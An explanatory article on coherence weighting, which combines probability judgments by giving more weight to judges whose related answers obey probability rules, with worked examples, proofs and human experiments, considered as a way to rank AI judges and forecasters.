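# Does weighting human judges by their coherence carry over to ranking AI judges?

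## How judges are weighted by coherence, and why it might help with AI

Coherence weighting is a method for combining several people's probability judgments when nobody yet knows the right answers. Each person gives probabilities for a few logically related statements, such as "A will happen", "B will happen" and "either A or B will happen". People whose numbers fit together better count for more in the group's average. Decision researchers developed the method for panels of human forecasters. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) found that it cut the error of the group's answer by more than a fifth in the best conditions they examined.

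Language models create a similar need. A drug company might ask five models how likely a compound is to pass its trial, or a software firm might use one model to grade another's output, and both have to decide which model to trust before anyone can check its answers. Some answers come too late to help with that choice. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out that long-term questions matter a great deal for decisions but resolve too far in the future to score a forecaster on now. In other cases, people lack the skill to judge the answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) consider models that outperform people, whose mistakes people are badly placed to recognise, and suggest looking for contradictions instead. For example, a person can find fault with a chess engine that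 gives opposite valuations to two versions of the same position without knowing the best move.

Coherence weighting does not require knowing the correct answers, only two or more logically related answers from each judge. Most other ways of weighting judges need either a record of past performance or an extra test. Agreement between judges can also be used without knowing the correct answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each of nine small language models is from the pattern of their agreements and disagreements. Coherence depends only on a judge's own answers, so it can be measured for a single system, and systems that make the same mistake do not raise each other's scores.

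A judge is any person or system that gives a probability or a verdict. An AI judge is a language model in that role, and an AI forecaster is a language model that gives probabilities for future events.

### Coherence and accuracy

Accuracy is how close a judgment is to the truth. Psychologists call it correspondence, and for decades they largely studied it apart from coherence, which is how well a judge's probabilities for related statements obey the rules of probability. Those rules are that no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to one, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues define coherence more generally in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, where a set of forecasts is coherent if and only if a single joint probability distribution over the underlying events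 implies all of them.

An example from the human experiments shows that coherent answers can be wrong. Let A be "Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon" and B be "Buzz Aldrin was the first man to set foot on the moon". Someone who knows the history gives A a probability of 1, B a probability of 0, and "A or B" a probability of 1. These answers are correct, and they are also coherent, even if the person has never heard of the addition rule. Someone certain that it was Aldrin answers 0, 1 and 1, which is equally coherent but wrong about both men.

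So correct answers to factual questions are always coherent, and an incoherent set of answers must contain at least one error. A coherent set can also contain errors, but Collins and colleagues argue that coherence can still help to pick out the people who know the answers. Someone who knows the answer will be consistent without trying, whereas someone who guesses at each statement separately will often contradict himself. Whether this happens often enough to be useful has to be tested, and results from students in a psychology experiment may not hold for language models.

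The experiments repeatedly use two measures of error, and lower is better on both. The mean absolute error is the average gap between the stated probability and the truth, where the truth is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps, so it penalises large mistakes more heavily. A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25.

### Working out an incoherence score

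Suppose a judge, Ben, considers two events that cannot both happen and gives P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.3 and P(A or B) = 0.7. The first two numbers add up to 0.9, so his estimates break the addition rule by 0.2.

The usual way to measure the fault is to find the coherent set that lies nearest to what Ben said, and then to measure how far away it is. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed this procedure as the coherent approximation principle. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the stated probabilities and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the nearest coherent ones, the incoherence score is the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

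$$\iota = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2}$$

Because the formula squares each change, the smallest correction that removes Ben's excess of 0.2 is spread evenly over his three numbers. Each shifts by 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067. P(A) falls to 0.533, P(B) falls to 0.233 and P(A or B) rises to 0.767, so 0.533 + 0.233 = 0.767 up to rounding. The score is $\sqrt{3 \times 0.067^2}$, or about 0.115. Lowering only P(A), to 0.4, would also remove the excess but would move his answers by a distance of 0.2.

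The procedure also covers rules that set a limit instead of an exact sum. Predd and colleagues give the example of a judge, Chris, who puts a statement p at 0.95, q at 0.00, and "p and q" at 0.60. The last number is too high, because "p and q" cannot be more likely than q alone. The nearest coherent set leaves p unchanged and moves the other two to 0.30, which gives ι ≈ 0.42. This is easy to work out by hand for three statements, but for hundreds of interlocking forecasts the problem is computationally intractable in general, because it includes deciding whether a large set of logical formulas can all be true together. This is one reason experimenters work with small groups of related questions.

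ι is a sum over statements, not an average, so a judge who answers more of them can accumulate a higher score, and a comparison is fair only between judges who answered the same questions. For a statement and its negation, ι also depends only on how far the two probabilities are from totaling 1, not on the probabilities themselves. For example, a judge who gives 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation has the same ι, about 0.07, as one who gives 0.89 and 0.01, because both pairs miss 1 by 0.1.

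Paleka and colleagues find it counter-intuitive to treat the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) as equally bad, so they measure incoherence by betting instead. For example, if Ben will trade at his own prices, a bettor can sell him a ticket on A and a ticket on B for 0.90 in total, buy from him a ticket on "A or B" for 0.70, and keep 0.20 whatever happens. This guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book, and Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest one possible as their measure of a model's incoherence. Paleka and colleagues use a market in which prices near 0 and 1 are more sensitive. Under their formula the first pair scores about 0.010 and the second about 0.057, more than five times as much. A ranking of AI systems by coherence can therefore depend on the choice of measure, and whether the ranking reflects accuracy is a separate question.

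### From scores to weights

The next step turns each judge's ι into a weight. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009), in *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty*, recommend giving more coherent judges larger weights, and later researchers have tried three formulas for doing so. In each formula, the tuning parameter β controls how sharply the weight falls as incoherence rises, and at β = 0 every judge counts equally.

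The exponential function, from Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, is

$$\omega = e^{-\beta \iota}$$

At β = 10, Ben's weight is $e^{-1.155}$, or about 0.315, where a perfectly coherent judge has a weight of 1. The standardized linear difference, from Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, compares each judge with the worst one in the group:

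$$\omega = \left(\frac{\max(\iota) - \iota}{\max(\iota)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The rank function, from Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, depends only on the order of the judges, from the most coherent down:

$$\omega = \left(\frac{1}{\text{rank}(\iota)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The group's answer to a question is then the weighted average of the judges' answers, $\sum_j \omega_j y_j / \sum_j \omega_j$. Collins and colleagues average the repaired probabilities in this way so that any gain comes from the weights and not from the repair.

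Ben has two colleagues, Ana and Cleo. Ana's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, which are perfectly coherent. Cleo's are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which break the addition rule by 0.4 and give her an ι of 0.231, twice Ben's. After repair, the probabilities for A are 0.8 for Ana, 0.533 for Ben and 0.367 for Cleo, and the plain average is 0.567. The weighted averages differ a good deal.

| Function | Weights of Ana, Ben and Cleo at β = 1 | Group's P(A) | Weights at β = 10 | Group's P(A) |
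|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1, 0.891, 0.794 | 0.583 | 1, 0.315, 0.099 | 0.710 |
| Standardized linear difference | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.711 | 1, 0.001, 0 | 0.800 |
| Rank | 1, 0.5, 0.333 | 0.648 | 1, 0.001, 0.00002 | 0.800 |

The same β has very different effects in different formulas. At β = 10, the exponential function still gives Ben some weight, while the other two give Ana nearly all of it. The standardized linear difference always gives the least coherent judge a weight of zero, however slight that judge's incoherence, and it is undefined when there is only one judge. Under the exponential function, a judge's weight depends only on that judge's own score. This is convenient for AI systems because adding a new model to the pool doesn't change the other models' weights.

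Listening to Ana helps the group only if she is right, which the calculation cannot show. If A is true, moving from 0.567 to 0.710 improves the Brier score on that statement from 0.188 to 0.084. If A is false, the move worsens the score from 0.321 to 0.504.

The method also requires choosing a value for the parameter β. Collins and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100, and could compare the results because they knew the correct answers. Someone pooling AI systems' judgments on questions without known answers can't make that comparison and must take a value from elsewhere, most likely from experiments on people or from questions with known answers.

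### Repairing, weighting and ranking

One score can serve three purposes, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

Repairing, or coherentization, replaces one judge's probabilities with the nearest coherent set. It doesn't compare judges, so it works for a user with only one model. For rules like the addition rule, the repaired set is provably at least as close to the truth overall as the original. But a repaired forecast may still be bad, and the repair doesn't show which model to use.

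Weighting judges on the question at hand uses their incoherence on that same question, known as endogenous incoherence. In the experiment with the moon example, people judged 60 topics, and each person's weight on a topic came from their ι on that topic. The same person could get a large weight on the moon landing and almost none on the next topic. Doing this with AI systems requires asking every candidate model every question and its related questions. With five models and three related statements, that makes fifteen queries, compared with one query for one model and one statement.

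Ranking judges in general uses other-question incoherence, which the literature calls exogenous. For topic 1, Collins and colleagues averaged each person's ι over topics 2 to 60 and used the average as that person's score. This assumes that coherence on some subjects helps predict accuracy on others, which is a stronger assumption than same-question weighting needs. With people, it worked less well than same-question weighting.

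Choosing an AI system in advance can mean ranking models by coherence. A firm that must pick one model to grade a year's worth of customer-service replies cannot wait to see how coherent the model is on each reply, so it has to run a consistency test beforehand and hope that the result carries over. Anyone who publishes a ranking of models by coherence makes the same assumption. Finding that a model's less consistent answers tend to be less accurate would support caution about those answers, but it would not show that the most consistent model is the most accurate.

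### Forecasts and verdicts

Everything so far assumes that a judge gives numbers. AI forecasters do, but AI judges that grade other systems often do not. A typical one reads two answers to a question and reports which is better, or that they are tied. Neither a single verdict nor a single forecast of 60% can break a rule of probability, so someone has to write related questions before coherence can be measured.

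For forecasters, Paleka and colleagues start from a base question and use a language model to write companion questions: its negation, a paraphrase, or its combination with another question. They then ask the forecaster each question separately and compare the answers with ten rules, the simplest of which is P(A) + P(not A) = 1. If a question and its supposed negation don't cover every outcome, say because they have different resolution criteria, a perfectly coherent forecaster will appear incoherent. Paleka and colleagues therefore had another model reject groups of questions that lacked the intended logical structure. Asking the questions separately matters because a model that sees a statement and its negation together can simply make the two probabilities add up to 1. Potash (2026) took the same precaution in *Latent Coherence*, sending each query in its own call.

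Judges that give verdicts instead of probabilities need different coherence rules. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each judge six candidate answers to a question and asked it to compare every pair in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. They count how often a judge's verdict fails to reverse when the two answers swap places. They also count the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the whole set to form a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For example, a judge that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X needs at least one change. Like ι, this second measure is the distance from the judge's answers to the nearest coherent set, but it counts changed verdicts, while ι measures how far the probabilities have to move.

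Fluri and colleagues used another kind of companion question, the same case with one fact changed. They found an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the criminal record. This test doesn't involve probabilities, and it can show that something is wrong even if no one knows whether bail was the right decision.

Another option is to ask the grading model for the probability that an answer is correct and, separately, the probability that it is incorrect, so that ι can be computed. But a judge that gives 50% for both is perfectly coherent by this measure, even if it hasn't looked at the answer. A model's stated probability also may not track the verdict it would have given. The human experiments that produced the weighting functions all used probabilities, so replacing ι with a count of contradictory verdicts extends the method beyond what they tested.

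## What coherence proves about accuracy

A judge's incoherence puts a lower limit on the judge's error. Mathematicians have also proved that correcting the incoherence improves the judge's score whatever turns out to be true. Both results concern one judge at a time, so weighting judges against each other needs a further assumption about who tends to be coherent.

### The least error an incoherent judge can have

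Since correct answers are always coherent, the truth can't be any nearer to a judge's answers than the nearest coherent set, which lies at a distance of ι:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - v_i)^2} \geq \iota$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false.

Ben gave 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.7 to "A or B", and his ι was 0.115. If A happens, his answers are 0.583 away from the truth. If B happens, or neither event does, they are 0.970 away. The inequality holds in every case, but by such a wide margin that we learn little from it about his accuracy. It guarantees only that his Brier score will be at least ι²/3, or 0.0044. His actual score will be 0.113 if A happens and 0.313 otherwise.

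The more incoherent a judge's answers are, the worse their best possible Brier score. Suppose Dora is certain that A will happen, certain that B will happen, and certain that neither will. Her answers for A, B and "A or B" are (1, 1, 0) and her ι is 1.155, so her Brier score can't be better than 0.444. It is 0.667 whatever happens. Eli knows nothing about the subject and spreads his belief evenly over the three possibilities, which gives him 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 2/3 for "A or B". His Brier score is 0.222 whatever happens. We can therefore tell that Eli's answers are better than Dora's without an answer key, though few pairs of judges differ this much.

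An ι of zero puts a judge's floor at zero but sets no ceiling on its Brier score. For example, someone certain that Aldrin was first is coherent but has a Brier score of 0.667, as bad as Dora's. Daoust (2020) makes the general point that a perfectly consistent system of beliefs can be entirely false.

The same reasoning works for AI judges that give verdicts instead of probabilities. Suppose a judge compares six answers pair by pair, and at least four of its verdicts would have to change to form a consistent ranking. If the true order is a consistent ranking, at least four of the verdicts are wrong. A judge whose verdicts need no changes may still have ranked the answers in reverse. The argument also depends on the truth obeying the coherence rule, so it can't establish a minimum error when companion questions are badly matched.

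### Why repair always helps

One forecast dominates another if it has a lower penalty in every possible circumstance. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti began the study of dominated forecasts, using squared error. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved more generally that every incoherent forecast is dominated by some coherent one, and that no coherent forecast is dominated.

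The theorem places three conditions on the scoring rule:

- Someone who believes a probability of p must expect the lowest penalty from announcing p, and from no other number. A rule with this property is called proper.
- The penalty must change continuously with the announced probability, although it may become infinite for certainty in a falsehood.
- The total penalty must be the sum of the penalties on the separate statements.

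Squared error meets all three conditions, and so does the logarithmic score, whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gave to what actually happened. Predd and colleagues also allow a different proper rule for each statement, and Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, extended the theorem to penalties that aren't sums over the statements. If honesty is only one of several announcements that minimize a judge's expected penalty, the coherent replacement is never worse but may not be better. For example, if a rule gives everyone a penalty of zero, no replacement can improve on it.

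The table gives the total squared error over the three statements for Ben's original answers, his repaired answers (0.533, 0.233 and 0.767), and his colleague Ana's answers (0.8, 0.1 and 0.9), which were coherent from the start.

| What happens | Ben, as stated | Ben, repaired | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.340 | 0.327 | 0.060 |
| B | 0.940 | 0.927 | 1.460 |
| Neither | 0.940 | 0.927 | 1.460 |

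Repair lowers Ben's penalty by 0.013 in every row, which is exactly ι². This follows from Pythagoras' theorem. For an exact rule like the addition rule, the coherent sets lie on a flat surface, and Ben's repaired answers are the point on it closest to his original ones. All the possible truths lie on the surface too, so the line from Ben's original answers to his repaired ones is at a right angle to the line from his repaired answers to the truth. For rules that only set a limit, the angle can exceed 90 degrees and the gain can exceed ι². Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to an event and 0.55 to a broader event that includes it. The repair moves both numbers to 0.75. It lowers the penalty by 0.08, which is ι², if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the broader one happens.

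Ana's column shows why none of this ranks judges. She is perfectly coherent and Ben is not, yet she does better than Ben only if A happens. In the other two rows she does much worse because she was more confident. The theorem compares Ben's answers only with his own repaired answers, so it places no limit on how Ana compares with either. It also implies that when two coherent judges disagree, each does better than the other in at least one possible circumstance, so their answers alone can't show which is more accurate.

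Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) shows that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, but that being less incoherent isn't the same as being more accurate. For example, if Ben moves halfway towards his repaired answers, his total penalty falls from 0.340 to 0.330 if A happens, and from 0.940 to 0.930 otherwise. If he instead leaves A and B alone and raises "A or B" to 0.9, he becomes perfectly coherent, but his penalty rises from 0.940 to 1.26 if neither event happens. A language model told to make its answers consistent might make either kind of change, and only the first is guaranteed to improve accuracy.

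Luck can also change which of two incoherent judges is more coherent. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic imagines two people with slightly incoherent beliefs about the bias of a coin. They toss it once and both revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If it lands on heads, the person who was more coherent before the toss remains so. If it lands on tails, the order reverses, although neither has reasoned worse. Babic gets this result by not rescaling the revised beliefs to total 1, since that would erase the incoherence he wants to follow. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a small difference in ι reflects a lasting difference between two judges.

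### Matching the repair to the score

The guarantee holds only if the repair uses the distance that matches the scoring rule. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that each proper scoring rule has its own measure of distance, and that the coherent set nearest by that measure scores better than the original. The straight-line distance in ι matches squared error, and repairing by it can fail badly under the logarithmic score. For example, if a judge gives 0.30 to A, 0.01 to B and 0.01 to "A or B", the nearest coherent set by straight-line distance is 0.155, 0 and 0.155. If B then happens, the repaired answers get an infinite logarithmic penalty because they gave B zero probability, while the original answers would have got a finite one.

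Absolute error isn't a proper rule. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for announcing it, 0.47 for announcing 0.65, and 0.40 for announcing 1, so exaggerating lowers the expected penalty. The theorem therefore doesn't cover absolute error, and repair can increase it whatever happens. Suppose a judge gives 0.3 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.8 to "A or B". The repaired answers are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. In every outcome, the total squared error falls by 0.03 and the total absolute error rises by 0.1. Repair lowers both errors for Ben, whose first two numbers added up to too much instead of too little. This matters for the human experiments because Collins and colleagues score their participants by absolute error. Since they average only repaired answers, any harm from the repair affects their weighted and unweighted averages alike.

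The average of coherent answers is coherent if every judge answers every question and keeps the same weight throughout. If some judges skip questions, the averages for different statements come from different people, so they may be incoherent and need repair. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* presents a method with provable guarantees for such groups. AI systems that decline some questions would create the same problem.

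### Swapping the possible worlds

Two judges can have the same ι and very different accuracy, and such pairs are easy to construct. A coherent judge's answers correspond to a set of weights on the possible worlds, which are the different ways things could turn out. Joyce's *Accuracy and Coherence* represents the possible worlds as the corners of a shape and the coherent beliefs as all the points inside it or on its boundary.

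In the moon example, moving all the weight from the world where Armstrong was first to the world where Aldrin was first changes the answers from the correct (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1), but ι stays at 0.

The swap also works for judges who aren't certain. Ana's answers put 0.8 on the world where A happens, 0.1 on the world where B happens and 0.1 on the world where neither does. Exchanging the first two probabilities produces a judge who answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If A happens, Ana's total squared error is 0.06 and her counterpart's is 1.46. Every sensible measure of incoherence gives both of them zero, whether it uses distance or guaranteed betting losses. Ben's counterpart answers 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. Both have an ι of 0.115, but if A happens, Ben's error is 0.34 and the counterpart's is 0.94. A weighting function that depends only on ι must give both judges in each pair the same weight.

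A similar dispute has taken place over attempts to read a language model's knowledge from its internal activity. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations without being given the correct answers. The researchers pair each question with "yes" and with "no", and train the probe so that its probabilities for the two versions total 1. Training also rewards confidence, because a probe that always gave 0.5 would otherwise score perfectly. They reasoned that truth has this kind of consistency and that few other features inside a model are likely to have it.

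*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) answered with two theorems. The first shows that a probe can reach the best possible score on the training objective by detecting any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. The second shows that for any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same score. As in the moon example, a probe that gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 is exactly as consistent as one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and the values can be swapped on any of the questions. In the paper's experiments, the method did sometimes pick out features other than knowledge.

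These theorems show what is possible, but whether coherence weighting works depends on what is common. Suppose 100 people answer the moon question. Thirty know it was Armstrong, 20 are sure it was Aldrin, and 50 guess, with an average answer of 0.5 for Armstrong. The average across all 100 is 0.55. If 45 of the guessers are incoherent and the group discards them, the average rises to 0.59. If instead 20 people know the answer and 30 are sure it was Aldrin, discarding the same guessers lowers the average from 0.45 to 0.41. Whether the method helps depends on the ratio of knowledgeable people to firmly mistaken ones, which discarding guessers doesn't change. This matters for AI judges because language models can also be consistently and confidently wrong.

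### How much weighting can gain

A short formula shows what has to be true for the weights to help. Let $w_j$ be the weight of judge $j$ and $e_j$ that judge's error, and let a bar denote the plain average over all the judges. Then

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j e_j}{\sum_j w_j} - \bar{e} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, e)}{\bar{w}} = \rho \cdot \sigma_e \cdot \frac{\sigma_w}{\bar{w}}$$

The left side is the weighted mean error minus the plain mean error, so a negative number is an improvement. Dividing the top and bottom of the weighted mean's fraction by the number of judges turns the top into the average of $w_j e_j$, which equals $\mathrm{Cov}(w,e) + \bar{w}\bar{e}$ by the definition of covariance, and the bottom into $\bar{w}$. Carrying out the division and subtracting $\bar{e}$ gives the middle expression. The last expression writes the same quantity as the correlation ρ between weight and error, times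 the standard deviation of the errors, times the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

The improvement is a product, so it is zero if any factor is zero. Weighting gains nothing if the weights are unrelated to error or the judges are all equally accurate, and almost nothing if the judges all get nearly the same weight. If more coherent judges make larger errors, ρ is positive and weighting makes accuracy worse.

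When the statements are true or false and the measure is absolute error, this is also the change in the group's error. Collins and colleagues explain why in the unweighted case. The truth is 0 or 1, so judges can't err on opposite sides of it, and their errors can't cancel out. The error of the plain average therefore equals the average of the judges' errors, however many judges there are. The same holds for a weighted average. If the correct answer is a probability, such as 30%, judges can fall on both sides of it, and then averaging alone reduces the error.

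Squared error works differently, even for true or false statements. A group's squared error is the weighted average of its members' squared errors minus the weighted variance of their answers, so disagreement within the group lowers it. Heavy weighting tends to shrink this reduction. If A is true, the repaired answers of Ana, Ben and Cleo have an average squared error of 0.220, and their disagreement subtracts 0.032. Exponential weights at β = 10 cut the average squared error to 0.105, but disagreement then subtracts only 0.021.

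One factor in the formula, the relative spread of the weights $\sigma_w / \bar{w}$, can be computed before anyone knows the correct answers. Errors between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and a correlation lies between -1 and 1, so weighting can change the mean error by at most half the relative spread. For example, if the weights for five AI systems have a relative spread of 0.02, weighting will raise or lower the mean error by at most 0.01.

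### When the judges are nearly alike

Suppose three judges have errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and ι of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so the more accurate judges are also more coherent. Their plain mean error is 0.333. The exponential function at β = 10 gives them weights of 1, 0.368 and 0.050, which lowers the mean error to 0.236. Now suppose the errors stay the same but each ι is ten times smaller, at 0, 0.01 and 0.03. Differences this small are realistic for the best systems, since Potash found two of seven frontier models coherent to within about two percentage points on average.

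| Quantity | ι of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 | ι of 0, 0.01 and 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1, 0.368, 0.050 | 1, 0.905, 0.741 |
| Correlation of weight and error | −0.929 | −0.999 |
| Standard deviation of errors | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Relative spread of weights | 0.836 | 0.121 |
| Change in mean error | −0.097 | −0.015 |
| Weighted mean error | 0.236 | 0.318 |

In the second case, coherence predicts accuracy almost perfectly, but the gain is less than a sixth as large because the weights are too similar to matter. A high correlation between coherence and accuracy across AI systems would therefore not show that coherence weighting is worth using.

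One remedy is a weighting function that ignores the size of the gaps. In both cases, rank weights at β = 1 are 1, 0.5 and 0.333 and reduce the mean error to 0.282. The standardized linear difference also gives the same weights in both cases, because it divides every score by the largest one. Raising β has the same effect for the exponential function, whose weights depend only on the product of β and ι, so β = 100 with the small scores gives exactly the weights that β = 10 gave with the large ones.

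All of these remedies enlarge accidental differences as well as real ones. If the true scores are 0, 0.01 and 0.03, a slight change in the wording of a question could reverse the measured order, so that the least accurate judge appears the most coherent. The mean error would then be 0.348 with the exponential function at β = 10, a little worse than the plain average. With rank weights it would be 0.391 at β = 1 and 0.500 at β = 10, because the worst judge would get nearly all the weight at β = 10. If the measured order were pure chance, the mean error over all possible orders would be 0.333 under any of the functions, so the group would gain nothing on average, and an unlucky order could make its answer much worse.

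The choice of β involves the same trade-off. If rewording a question shifts a model's ι by 0.02, its exponential weight changes by a factor of about 1.2 at β = 10 and about 7.4 at β = 100. So it matters how much of a model's incoherence would survive a rewording. Potash treats the variation between wordings as noise and the remainder as persistent incoherence. Averaging ι over many questions would also cancel much of the noise, but it would produce a general measure of the model's coherence, and general measures were the weaker guide with people.

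## Experiments with human judges

Most experiments on coherence weighting combine the same people's answers with and without weights, then compare both results with the truth. The earliest studies repaired people's answers but gave everyone equal weight, so they are evidence for repair, not weighting.

### Repair with equal weights

Predd and colleagues tried their repair algorithm on forecasts from five panels. Business students at Rice University in Texas forecast the performance of ten stocks in the third quarter of 2000, and other Rice students forecast economic indicators for the end of 2001. Two panels of self-proclaimed basketball enthusiasts each forecast a Houston Rockets game, and a panel of Houston homeowners judged events related to local house prices and pollution. Everyone judged 10 simple events and 24 compound ones, such as "p and q" or "p or not q".

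The table gives the average judge's Brier score. For the last column, the algorithm pools the whole panel's forecasts and looks for a single coherent set as close as possible to all of them, weighting every judge equally.

| Panel | Judges | As stated | Each judge repaired | Plain average of the panel | Panel pooled and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
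| Economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repair always lowers the Brier score of an incoherent judge, so some improvement was certain in advance. In the experiment, the average judge's score improved by between 9% and 19%. Pooling and repairing the panel together also beat the plain average every time, by between 3% and 14%. But repair didn't make bad forecasters good. The stock forecasters still scored 0.273 after repair, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

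Predd and colleagues also measured accuracy as the average probability that judges gave to events that happened minus the average they gave to events that didn't. Repair can lower this number, but raised it on all five panels, from 0.064 to 0.109 for the stock forecasters. Pooling the panel raised it further only on stocks.

Collins and colleagues credit a later paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), with showing that coherence weighting improved forecasts of sports and the economy. The paper's abstract reports gains "competitive" with rival methods but doesn't mention weighting by coherence, so it is safer to count it as more evidence for repair.

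### Adding the weights

Wang and colleagues tested their coherence penalty on one existing set of forecasts and on simulated data. Two years later, in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, they applied weights to nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people, roughly 30 each. They tried two measures of a judge's likely credibility, and the weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than forecasts made coherent without weights.

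This is a good comparison because both sides used repair and only the weights differed. But with half a million estimates, a statistically significant gain can still be tiny.

Some forecasts of the same election were biased in a way that a coherence check can't detect. In *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, Miller, Wang and colleagues surveyed more than 19,000 people and found that partisans gave higher probabilities to their favored candidate. Education and skill with numbers reduced this bias. The biases balanced out across the group, and its forecasts were highly accurate. A partisan who overrates Barack Obama's chances in every state can still be perfectly coherent. If one party's supporters were more coherent than the other's, coherence weighting would upset the balance that made the group accurate.

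*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, by Karvetski and colleagues, used far fewer people but controlled the order of the questions. Its 58 psychology undergraduates judged 60 topics with four statements each: A, not A, B, and "A or B". In the first experiment, 30 students went through all the other topics before seeing another statement from the same one. In the second, 28 students judged all four statements on a topic in a row. Collins and colleagues call these the spaced and grouped conditions.

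Karvetski and colleagues repaired the judges' incoherent answers and weighted the judges by their coherence. This improved accuracy, measured by the Brier score, by up to 30% over a simple average, though some of the gain may come from the repair.

They also found that leaving the statement "not A" out of the incoherence score made the weighted forecasts more accurate. Many people answer 50% when they mean "I don't know", which researchers call the fifty–fifty blip. Someone who gives 0.5 to both A and "not A" gets full weight. But if A and B are mutually exclusive and the same person gives 0.5 to A, to B and to "A or B", the first two add up to 1 instead of 0.5. That makes ι 0.289, and the exponential function at β = 10 gives a weight of 0.056. A judge who knows nothing can therefore get full weight or almost none, depending on the choice of related questions.

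The extra questions take time, but few are necessary. In *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, Olson and Karvetski (2013) used sets with one probability of primary interest and two additional judgments that served only to measure coherence.

In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan and colleagues varied how people gave their probabilities. Some methods ask for a probability directly, while the ratio method asks how much more likely one outcome is than another. For example, if A is twice as likely as B, B is three times as likely as C, and exactly one of them must happen, then their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Repair always improved accuracy. Weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated test questions.

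Two studies applied the method to problems from intelligence analysis. Agencies have traditionally expected analysts to rely on subject knowledge and critical thinking, aided by structured techniques such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst compares the evidence with several rival explanations. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found reason to doubt that this technique works and saw more promise in repairing and combining the analysts' probabilities statistically. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) continued this work in *Improving probability judgment in intelligence analysis*. Both studies used Bayesian problems, in which people revise a probability in the light of new evidence, and this affects what their results show.

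### The reanalysis of trivia questions

These studies used different weighting functions, questions and measures of error, so their gains are hard to compare. Collins and colleagues therefore applied the same methods to two existing datasets. The first came from the 58 students and their 60 topics.

They simulated groups by picking students at random, one at a time and with repeats allowed, until each group had 100 members. At every size from 1 to 100, they computed the group's mean absolute error with a plain average and with each of the three weighting functions, at β = 1, 10 and 100. They did this with both same-question and other-question incoherence, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. They also recorded how often the weighted group beat the unweighted one, counting ties as losses for the weighted group.

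Same-question weights cut the error of the plain average by up to 21.4%, which would reduce an error of 0.30 to about 0.24. The best result came from rank weights at β = 100 in groups of 100, although all three weighting functions gave nearly identical errors at β = 100 in groups of more than four. Raising β from 1 to 10 helped more than raising it from 10 to 100, and adding members beyond the tenth helped very little.

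Weighting worked better in the spaced condition. For groups of two, it beat the plain average in more than 82% of the draws with every weighting function Collins and colleagues used, and for groups of 11 or more it did so in every draw. In the grouped condition, it beat the plain average in as few as about 59% of the draws for groups of two, and it took groups of at least 27 to do so in every draw.

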